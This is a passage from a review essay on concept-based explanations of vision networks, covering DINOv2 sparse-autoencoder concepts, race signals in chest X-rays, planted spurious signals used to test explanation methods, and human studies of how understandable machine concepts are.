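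The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. A network that ignored the order would give both pictures the same answer and fail. With nine categories, guessing would succeed for 1/9 × 1/9 of the pairs, or about 1.2 per cent.

| Network | How it learned | Accuracy on ImageNet | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel windows | Category labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |
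| BagNet, 33-pixel windows | Category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, a vision transformer of the same size | Matching images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a vision transformer | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |

Although the BagNets classify ordinary photographs quite well, they score close to chance on this test. Networks that pass it are therefore unlikely to do so by using the seams where two pieces meet, because many of those details fit inside a BagNet's window. ResNet-50, the convolutional network that HU-MCD and MCD explain, scored 16.7 per cent. The best of the 86 networks in the study came close to human performance.

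The two ViT-B/16 networks have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, yet one scores more than three times as high as the other. All the scores in the table are close to multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test used only 72 pairs, but a gap of 54 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison shows that a network's design alone doesn't determine whether it uses arrangement. It doesn't show whether the training data or the training method matters more, because the networks differed in both. Rajesh and colleagues had found that design mattered more than training, but they measured 15 other properties and compared a narrower range of training methods.

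Several training methods that made networks favour shape over texture when the two conflicted in a picture also had little or no effect on the configural shape score. A network can apparently become less sensitive to texture without becoming better at combining pieces into a whole.

To find out how DINOv2 recognises these pictures, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in one part of the network at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could use information only from patches one or two steps away, especially if the restriction was in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant patches. The network therefore depends on long-range connections for this task.

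They also compared activations for different pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high-scoring transformer, two pictures made of the same pieces produced especially similar activations. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference, and two different pictures of a wolf produced more similar activations than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. In ResNet-50, shared pieces mattered most even in the last layers.

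So we can't assume that loose pieces are enough for the best newer networks, as they were for older convolutional ones. But high scores don't show that the newer networks represent human-like parts. The pieces in the test are squares from a grid, and one square might contain half an ear and some background. A network could respond to the arrangement of patches, edges or larger regions without ever representing the ear as a part. Doshi and colleagues say that the test concerns the configuration of whole objects and doesn't directly examine how networks build objects from parts.

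### Parts that a network recognises from elsewhere

Some networks are trained to recognize parts that people have labelled. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "long beak", and then uses only those predictions to choose a category. This training should make it more likely than most networks to learn human-like parts.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether the predictions depend on the right parts of the image. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels needed to determine it, such as the pixels on a bird's tail for the tail's colour. They blacked out either that region or the region of an unrelated concept and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the prediction changed.

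| Pictures | Change after hiding the concept's own region | Change after hiding an unrelated region |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Artificial images of triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |

For birds, it made almost no difference which region was hidden. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour when the tail was hidden. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the colour from the head or body. This works if the colours usually match, but it means the "tail colour" prediction isn't based on the tail.

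Jain and colleagues found that black patches can disturb convolutional networks wherever they are, so the masking itself may cause part of the change from hiding an unrelated region. That wouldn't explain why hiding the tail had so little effect, and Raman and colleagues confirmed their results with patches of average colour instead of black.

Each place in the artificial images contained a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so a shape in one place gave no information about the shapes elsewhere. The model's predictions for these images depended mostly on the concept's own region, which suggests that it uses other regions when they are informative, as they are for birds. But the separation wasn't complete even here. Raman and colleagues could completely alter the predictions without touching that region, by making changes designed to mislead the model. Such changes are unlike anything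 in ordinary pictures, so they are weaker evidence about normal behaviour than the masking test.

Newer versions of these models didn't solve the problem for birds. In one, hiding the concept's own region changed the prediction by 0.035, and hiding an unrelated region changed it by 0.034. The predictions were more stable than before but no more dependent on the right region. Training with more varied combinations of concepts made predictions on the artificial images less sensitive to changes in the other shapes, and the same was true for birds and everyday scenes.

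A concept can therefore be named after a part, and predict that part's properties accurately, while its evidence is spread over the whole object. For a tail concept, much of the evidence would then lie outside the tail, so showing the network only the tail would remove that evidence and hiding only the tail would leave it in place.

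## Are concepts that cross unit boundaries used, and are they missed?

A patch of grass can carry evidence about the rabbit sitting on it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found concepts like this in the vision transformer DINOv2, along with several others that don't fit inside one part or patch. Their study is evidence that networks represent such concepts. They found them by reading single tokens, so the study is also evidence that this common method doesn't miss them all.

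### A concept dictionary for DINOv2

DINOv2-B, the version of DINOv2 in the study, turns a picture into 261 tokens: 256 patches, four register tokens, and one token that summarises the whole picture. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of all 261 tokens for 1.4 million photographs. The autoencoder has 32,000 features, of which about eight are active at each token. Sparse autoencoders often find different features when retrained. To make the results more stable, the researchers required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The features reproduce just over 88 per cent of the variance in the activations.

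They used a linear readout, which multiplies an activation by a list of weights, to find which features matter for a task. As in HU-MCD, the resulting score is the sum of one contribution per concept and a remainder. These contributions show which concepts the readout uses, but not which ones DINOv2's own layers use.

For rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important features was what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept, which is active on background patches and inactive on the animal. It looks like a background detector. To check, they hid random parts of a picture thousands of times and, for each place, averaged the feature's activity over the runs in which that place was visible. The averages were highest on the animal, and the feature switches off on the grass when the rabbit is hidden.

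Fel and colleagues interpret this as a kind of negation, meaning that the object exists, but not here. The masking test supports the claim that the feature depends on the animal, but negation is harder to establish. Self-attention might simply spread the information that the picture contains a rabbit to every patch. The few features active on the rabbit's patches might then be those for ears and fur, with the general rabbit feature active only in the background. Fel and colleagues report the pattern for a wide range of categories but don't say how many.

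Segmentation, the task of assigning each patch to an object or surface, depended on different features. The 50 most important were all active along outlines, such as the edges of ears, towers or a sea urchin's spines.

For estimating depth, the researchers altered pictures in five ways and grouped the 100 most important features by how they reacted. Three families emerged:

- perspective, such as lines that converge in the distance
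- shadows and gradual changes in lighting
- abrupt changes between detailed and smooth areas

Many features reacted to more than one kind of cue. The label "shadows" is also uncertain, because the filter that removed shadows affected the third family too.

The third family resembles the high-low frequency detectors that Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described in a convolutional network in 2021. Such a detector helps the network find an animal's edge where its fur meets an out-of-focus background, even if both sides have the same colour. A segmentation model would probably put the two sides of that edge into different units.

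Other vision transformers may not have the same depth concepts. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one shared dictionary on DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer. The three networks shared concepts for colours, shapes, parts and objects, but DINOv2 also had features the other two lacked.

### What register tokens carry

Fel and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each DINOv2 feature's activity spreads over the model's 261 positions. A feature equally active everywhere has an entropy of log₂ 261, or about 8 bits, while one equally active on the four registers and nowhere else has 2 bits. Most features were spread widely, but hundreds were active only on registers, which don't correspond to any image patch. The images that activated these features most strongly shared motion blur, lighting, lens distortion or artistic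 style.

Visual similarity among a feature's strongest examples is fairly weak evidence of what the feature represents. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, tested the registers by changing them. They trained a separate decoder network to redraw photographs from DINOv2's activations, then kept a photograph's patches and swapped in the registers from a copy with altered colours. The average colour of the redrawn picture moved towards that of the altered copy.

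The researchers also swapped in registers from unrelated photographs. In all 20 cases, the amount of fine detail in the redrawn picture moved towards that of the other photograph, and in 19 the brightness did too. So registers carry information about overall appearance. The researchers' decoder used this information, but DINOv2 might not need it to recognise a rabbit.

The patches also carry information about colour. The average of the patch activations alone accounted for 73.5 per cent of the variation in pictures' mean colour, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0 per cent. A researcher who discards the registers loses the features found only there, but could still recover much of the information about a picture's tint by averaging the patch activations.

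In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) instead found mainly high-level categories when they trained a sparse autoencoder on the registers at the eighth layer of a smaller DINOv2. The difference in model and layer could explain the disagreement, and so could the way the features were labeled. A vision-language model labeled each feature by describing the image patches associated with it, but a register corresponds to no patch, so these descriptions may not show what its features respond to.

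Deleting the five most active register features lowered the similarity of the model's patch representations to the originals by 48.2 per cent, and deleting the five least active ones lowered it by 47.1 per cent, so the choice of features hardly mattered. Replacing one whole register with its average had almost no effect, but replacing a second caused a sudden collapse. The network clearly depends on its registers, but these results can't show that it depends on any particular concept in them.

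### Race in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a practical example of evidence with no clear location. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally think is impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a network scores a random patient from a group higher than a random patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained to diagnose disease could use the same signal and make different errors for different groups.

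The researchers tried to find the signal by removing information from the images, and it was present at more than one scale. When a filter kept only coarse variation, performance fell clearly only once the images were very blurred. When a filter kept only fine detail, performance stayed high even when no anatomy was recognisable. Predictions were still better than chance at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels.

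The signal is also spread across the image. Gichoya and colleagues divided the images into a 3 by 3 grid and found that removing any one cell made little difference to performance. In most cases, a single cell gave almost the same performance as the whole image, although some cells contained little information. When they covered the regions that heat maps marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

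These results show a signal that is repeated across the image, which is different from a concept that requires several regions together. If any one of nine cells is enough for a prediction, removing one cell changes nothing, and each cell's Shapley value is only 1/9 because each has a one-in-nine chance of being added first. Showing the network a single cell would reveal that it is enough. Isolating units can therefore work better than removing them one at a time when the signal is repeated.

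Gichoya and colleagues couldn't identify the signal. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and removing information about bone density made little difference. They doubted that local differences in how hospitals take X-rays were responsible, because the networks also worked on data from other hospitals.

Later work attributes more of race prediction to imaging practice. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites William Lotter's finding that technical settings, such as the view from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a great deal to race prediction. It also cites a study in which John Burns and colleagues predicted race from the grey-level histogram alone. A histogram counts the pixels at each brightness but doesn't record their positions, so no region of the image corresponds to this evidence.

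A network that can predict race when trained to do so won't necessarily use race in a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen therefore started with networks trained to detect disease and tested how well a new readout could predict race from their activations. On images from another hospital system, they compared three ways of preparing the X-rays:

| Preparation | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
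| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs masked | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Race was much harder to predict from these activations than in the earlier study. Cropping made it slightly harder still and barely worsened diagnosis, but it made no real difference on images from the hospital system that supplied the training data. Changing the image as a whole may also help. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports that image augmentation, which trains a network on randomly altered copies of images, lowers the detection of race.

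In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for differences between X-rays that a race classifier had confidently labelled White and those it had confidently labelled Asian. The leading differences included the positions of catheters and breathing tubes, and normal findings were more common among the X-rays labelled Asian. Shen and colleagues conclude that non-biological factors largely explain the classifier's performance.

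The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. RadDiff describes how two sets of images differ but doesn't test whether the classifier used those differences. It also looks for findings a radiologist might put into words, so it would be unlikely to report a slight shift in grey levels. And a catheter's position can't explain why most ninths of an X-ray were each enough for the earlier networks.

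### Which methods could find these concepts

The DINOv2 results show that methods with small units can find some concepts that cross unit boundaries. Self-attention had already combined evidence from different tokens, so the dictionary could find the result at a single token. Methods that show the network only a piece of a picture are less able to find such concepts, because the network can't use evidence outside that piece.

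The last column of the table below reports what Fel and colleagues found. The other two columns are inferences from how ACE and CRAFT prepare their inputs, not test results.

| Concept | Superpixel shown alone (ACE) | Crop shown alone (CRAFT) | All tokens of the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Elsewhere" | Missed, because the animal is gone | Possible if the crop includes some of the animal | Found |
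| Object outline | Easily confused with the edge of the cut-out | Probably found | Found |
| Change from detailed to smooth | Usually missed if the cut runs along the change | Probably found | Found |
| Converging lines | Fragments, such as a single line | Only in large crops | Found |
| Shadows and gradual lighting | Fragments, or one piece for a sharp shadow | Partly, depending on the crop's size | Found |
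| Blur, lens effects and style | Fragments | Partly | Found, mainly on registers |

Even when a crop contains the right evidence, CRAFT may not separate the concept. It averages the activations over all positions in the crop, so an "Elsewhere" pattern on the grass and a fur pattern on the rabbit end up in the same row. If the two nearly always occur together, the factorisation is unlikely to put them into different concepts. Blur poses a further problem because both methods enlarge small pieces before passing them to the network, which makes the pieces less sharp.

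A concept can also be present in the pieces of an input without being visible in the explanation. If a method groups pieces of an X-ray by their activations, it might return groups that look like shoulder, rib and lung. The activations in all of them could carry the signal for the patient's race, but a user would see only a list of body parts.

The "Elsewhere" concept shows a different failure, in which the method finds the concept but the user misreads it. Fel and colleagues warn against assuming that a concept is about the place where it is active. A heat map of this feature highlights grass, so a user would naturally conclude that the classifier relies on grass. Fel and colleagues' masking test guards against this mistake by measuring which parts of the picture the feature depends on. But if the signal appears in several places, a test that hides only one of them can still mislead, because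 the remaining copies keep the feature active.

Reading every token also has limits. Many methods discard the registers, so they miss features that are active only there. The choice of layer matters too. Fel and colleagues could read a patch's exact position from the activations up to the eighth layer, but only a rough position from the last layers. A dictionary trained on the last layer might therefore miss a concept that depends on exact distances. This is also an inference, and a network could keep the distance while discarding the positions.

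None of the concept families in the study is a relation between two particular objects, such as a logo above wheels. Doshi and colleagues showed that a DINOv2 model is sensitive to how pieces are arranged, so the model must represent something about arrangement. It remains open whether a single dictionary feature would describe what it represents.

Fel and colleagues also question whether separate directions are the right way to describe concepts. They suggest that each activation is a sum of several mixtures, for example one that places a token among the animals and another that places it among the colours. A concept would then be a region of the activation space instead of a direction, and a sparse autoencoder might split it among several features. They present their evidence as compatible with this idea, not as proof.

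### Signals that researchers planted

Researchers can't count how many concepts DINOv2's dictionary missed because nobody has a complete list of the concepts the model uses. They can instead plant a signal in a network's training data, check that the network relies on it, and test whether an explanation reveals it.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in the training pictures of a single category: a small hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had put into other categories. They counted the network as relying on the signal if it then moved more than 85 per cent of those pictures to the category trained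 with the signal.

The researchers compared each attribution method's heat map with an ideal one that marked only the planted signal, where a similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. For the tag on hand X-rays, the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they marked it. But they also tended to mark the tag for a network that didn't rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. All four did poorly on blur.

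TCAV gave a similar result. When the researchers supplied examples of the tag or the stripes as a concept, its scores showed that the network relied on them, but supplying examples of blur did not expose the network's reliance on blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores for a network that relied on a planted signal were similar to those for a normal one.

In a further test, 200 people rated on a scale of 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some of them knew which signals might be present. These people gave a classifier with a planted signal a median rating of 2 with TCAV and 4 with no explanation. People who didn't know about the signals gave it a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Explanations may have made this second group more cautious, but they didn't lead them to reject the classifier.

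The failure on blur is striking because the researchers knew exactly what to look for. But blur was an imperfect test of cross-cutting concepts because it occupied a definite region, the background. It may have been hard to detect because it is a property of a region and not a thing in it. The study also covered attribution, TCAV and a method that ranks training examples, none of which discovers concepts by itself. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals.

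Planted or known signals are easier to find when they are small, colourful objects. In one large collection of skin photographs, coloured stickers appear mainly with harmless growths. *S²COPE* (2026) describes a concept discovery method that found these stickers without labels for them and gave them names such as "orange circular marker". Filtering with these concepts found 83.4 per cent of the affected photographs, with 95.5 per cent precision. When stickers were added to photographs of dangerous growths, the classifier got 74.9 per cent of them wrong. Retraining it on the filtered data reduced this to 59.9 per cent.

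*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied SpRAy, a method that groups images by the similarity of their heat maps, to microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. The colours differ slightly between hospitals. A few images also had a black bar across them, and all of these happened to be in one category. SpRAy separated the images with the bar but missed the colour cast, which covers the whole image.

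In the same study, SpRAy often grouped photographs of faces by background colour rather than by gender, as the researchers wanted. So it can detect a widespread colour difference, at least a strong one. In both cases it found the most conspicuous pattern, not the one the researchers were looking for. The black bar was also a real correlation in the data, so finding it wasn't a mistake.

More recent test sets only partly suit the question. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) adds watermarks to every training image of the handwritten digit 6. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes a larger set with 1,000 known concepts, but each is a three-digit number in one of eight slots, so every concept has a location.

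The second paper's "Square" data comes closer. The task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and in 98 per cent of the training pictures the brightness of the background reveals the answer. A network that relies on the background uses a property spread over nearly the whole picture, but a single background patch would be enough to detect it, as with the repeated signal in X-rays. A stricter test would plant a relation, such as a circle above a triangle, and ensure that neither shape alone predicts the answer. Researchers could then compare how well discovery methods with different units find that relation.

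### How much of the output the concepts explain

Without a planted signal, researchers can still measure how much of a network's output the discovered concepts reproduce. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier measures give scores that are too high. For example, the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues uses an extra network to turn concepts back into activations, a calculation that a user who sees only the concepts and their importance can't do.

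Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, allows only multiplication and addition. It multiplies the amount of each concept in a picture by the concept's importance for a category, then adds up the results to get the category's score. After converting the scores to probabilities, it compares them with the network's own:

error = ½ × the sum of |p − p̂| over all categories,

where p is the network's probability and p̂ is the one from the concepts. If the network gives three categories 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the concepts give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0), or 0.3. An error of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

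They applied SURF to a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about 100 categories, with five concepts per category:

| Concepts from | Error in the probabilities | Same top category as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Completeness-based method | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| Random directions and importance scores | 0.883 | 1.3% |

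Concepts can match a network's top category without matching its probabilities. CRAFT's concepts usually gave the same top category as the network, but their probabilities were almost as far from the network's as those from random concepts. Even the sparse autoencoder's probabilities were substantially off.

These errors don't measure how many cross-cutting concepts the methods missed. According to Kumar and Ahuja, much of the error arises because most of the methods find a category's concepts using only pictures of that category, then have to apply them to pictures of everything else. Someone who only wants to know why a picture counts as a police van may not care how well the police-van concepts describe a piano. SURF works only at the final layer, after the network has averaged over the whole picture. If the arrangement of logo and wheels affects that average, a missing direction for the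 arrangement would add to the error, but so would a missing direction for tyres.

The choice of unit may still have played a part. HU-MCD, which uses human-like segments from Segment Anything as its units, had a lower error than the grid-based MCD when both methods used few concepts. With more concepts, both improved and MCD had the lower error. The units may not be the only cause, because the two methods also differ in how they feed pieces to the network.

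## Can people understand concepts that are not parts?

A classifier may rely on concepts that are not parts, such as the logo being above the wheels or a slight blur across the whole picture. If people can't understand such a concept, finding it helps them little, so a method restricted to parts is not much worse for missing it. Several studies have tested how well people understand a network's concepts, but few directly compare parts with other kinds of concept.

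### Pointing at features and describing them

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from category labels. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to the network's classification. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and an image generated to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture or described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

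The location score compares the clicked point with the rest of the new picture's heat map. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and let p_μ be the share with a value below the average. A click on an above-average point scores

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ).

If 70 per cent of pixels are below the average and 85 per cent are below the clicked point, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3, or 0.75. A separate model measured how well the descriptions matched the feature's pictures, and another measured how similar different people's descriptions were.

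| Network | Location score (out of 100) | Match with pictures | Agreement between people | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, category labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, category labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

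All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, a model of about the same size, on location, match and agreement. People were most confident about DINOv2's features even though DINOv2 scored lowest on location and agreement, so confidence is poor evidence that someone understands a feature.

The foundation models were also better classifiers, so the more capable models scored lower in this comparison. But Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance on classification, segmentation or grouping patches into objects, and they conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. Six networks are too few to establish that, since a study this small could easily miss a real relationship. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77.

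In an earlier study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) also found that larger models and training sets didn't make networks easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 neurons and channels in nine networks. People saw examples and chose which of two new pictures activated the neuron more strongly. With photographs as examples, they were right about 80 per cent of the time, but they did much worse when the difference in activation between the two pictures was smaller. Colin and colleagues showed that people can partly solve this task by elimination. With examples that revealed almost nothing about the neuron, people were still right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

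Locality, or how concentrated a feature's activity is in a small area, was the best predictor of a network's scores in the 2026 study. Across the six networks, it correlated at 0.91 with the location score and at 0.99 with the match between descriptions and pictures. Colin and colleagues suggest that a small active area gives people something definite to look at. They also speculate that foundation models may owe some of their success to "superhuman" features that people can't readily understand.

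This is the best evidence here that people find part-like concepts easier, but the test favours those concepts. Someone who understands that a feature detects blur across the whole picture has no particular place to click. The researchers trained the autoencoders only on patches, so features found only on register tokens were absent, and they excluded features active on more than 10 per cent of patches. Scoring descriptions against whole pictures instead of small crops gave similar results, which strengthens the finding. But participants always learned about a feature from heat maps and example pictures, so the study can't show whether they would have understood diffuse features better with a different display.

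### How many concepts people can use

Even familiar concepts become hard to use when there are too many of them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people to mark each concept on a list, such as a bed, a lamp or a cup, as present or absent in photographs of scenes like bedrooms. Their answers determined the explanation's scores for four possible scene categories. The participants then chose the category they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw example pictures for each category instead of concepts.

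| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | Not asked | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

(For the concept groups, the last column counts the category with the highest score, based on what each person had marked.)

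With longer lists of concepts, participants took more time, recognised a smaller share of the concepts, and were no better at predicting the network's answer. Results varied so much between people that the advantage of eight concepts over example pictures could be due to chance. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6 per cent preferred 64, although they could see how accurate each explanation was. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts.

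These were ordinary concepts with ordinary names, so the difficulty also affects explanations built from parts. The limit is on how many concepts a person has to check at once, not on how many a method may find. A dictionary of 32,000 features can still give a short explanation if only a few of them matter for a given picture.

The choice of unit affects how quickly an explanation reaches this limit. If superpixels split a yellow tint into "yellow sky", "yellow road" and "yellow wall", one property takes up three places on the list. A single concept for the tint would leave room for two other concepts, provided people could understand it.

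### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from a machine comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They then taught some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

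AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along a continuation it preferred with those along weaker ones. For each concept, they looked for a vector v whose dot product with z, the activation for a whole board position, was higher at every step of the preferred continuation than in the weaker ones. For plans that avoid something, the dot product had to be lower. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of the absolute values of its entries, which tends to give a vector with many zeros.

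Most candidates didn't survive the selection that followed:

- *Difficulty*: the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.
- *Teachability*: an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves for a concept, had to improve on new positions after training on examples. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- *Novelty*: patterns in AlphaZero's games had to describe the concept vector better than patterns in human games did. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

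Together, the last two steps kept only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

In one example, AlphaZero's idea spans several moves, so no single piece or position contains it. A grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop elsewhere, provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough to justify giving up the queen a few moves later.

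Each grandmaster solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
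| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3. Even then, the gain is more than twice its standard error.

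The cause of the gain is less clear. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept's examples with random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the random positions helped much less. They did not run this comparison with the grandmasters. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept, which seems right because it had only four players.

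The method also started from sequences of whole-board positions. The study therefore provides some evidence that people can learn concepts that aren't parts, but it can't show that a method restricted to small pieces would find them. World champions also have years of practice in recognising patterns across moves, so a radiologist or an ordinary user may not learn an unfamiliar visual concept as easily.

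### When good scores come from leaving things out

An explanation method can score higher in tests with people by leaving out the concepts they find difficult. Suppose a network uses 20 concepts. People correctly name 12 of them 90 per cent of the time and the other eight 30 per cent of the time, for an average of 66 per cent. If the method leaves out the eight difficult concepts, its average rises to 90 per cent, but it covers only 12 of the 20 concepts.

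This selection effect applies to HU-MCD's user tests as well as ACE's. Good scores show that people can understand the selected concepts, but not that the lists of concepts are complete. Using connected regions as units can filter out concepts before anyone looks at the results. These scores are more informative alongside a measure of how much of the network's output the concepts explain.

The AlphaZero study also selected its concepts, but by whether another network could learn them rather than whether people could name them. This test probably favours human vocabulary less, but the result still applies only to the small minority of candidates that were teachable.

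Defenders of readable concepts can reply that an explanation is of little use if nobody can check it. A doctor who learns only that "direction 4,117" raised the probability of a disease can't tell whether the network relied on a tumour or a hospital tag. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that the test of whether a scientific discovery is comprehensible should be whether people can use what a machine has learned. Even a complete list of concepts would fail this test if the concepts were unintelligible.

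The reply is convincing when a user has to act on an explanation alone. But people can check a concept without a name for it, for example by predicting when it will be active or by changing the input and watching the output. The grandmasters improved without names for the concepts they were shown. Nobody in the study by Gichoya and colleagues could say what revealed race in chest X-rays, yet knowing that a signal existed gave hospitals a reason to test diagnostic networks for unequal errors. Researchers can also use a concept that ordinary users never see.

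Some of the difficulty may also come from a lack of words for these concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They answer the objection that "we can't understand what we can't describe" by saying that a long description may be possible but is too cumbersome for conversation. A new word would also remind people that the machine's concept may differ from the nearest human one, as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concept differs from "grass".

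Hewitt and colleagues cite the AlphaZero concepts as "alien, but learnable". A test with four players and no comparison group is too little evidence for that conclusion, but it is a reasonable hypothesis to test.

### Separating the concept from the display

People may fail to understand a concept because it is too hard for them, or because the display is a poor way to show it. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report an experiment that shows how much the display might matter. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of artificial animal made of blocks. The main difference was the position of the legs relative to the spine, which is a relation between parts. The network also used the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks, but hardly depended on the background or the animal's posture.

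The researchers assigned 240 people to one of three displays and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw automatically discovered concepts as highlighted regions. Another saw whole pictures in a grid, sorted by the network's answer. The third saw each picture change gradually as the network's answer changed. Participants then judged whether each attribute mattered to the network, so guessing would be right half the time.

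| Attribute | Relevant? | Highlighted regions | Sorted grid | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 45.8% | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour | Yes | 32.2% | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 32.2% | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | No | 18.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 32.2% | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Everyone who saw the legs move recognised that leg position mattered, but fewer than half of those who saw highlighted regions did. One participant in the second group expected only the legs and the ends of the spine to light up, but found that the highlighting always covered the whole animal. Another couldn't tell whether the highlighting meant that the animal's colour, shape or rotation mattered. The gradual changes also misled some people into thinking that the background mattered, because they altered it slightly.

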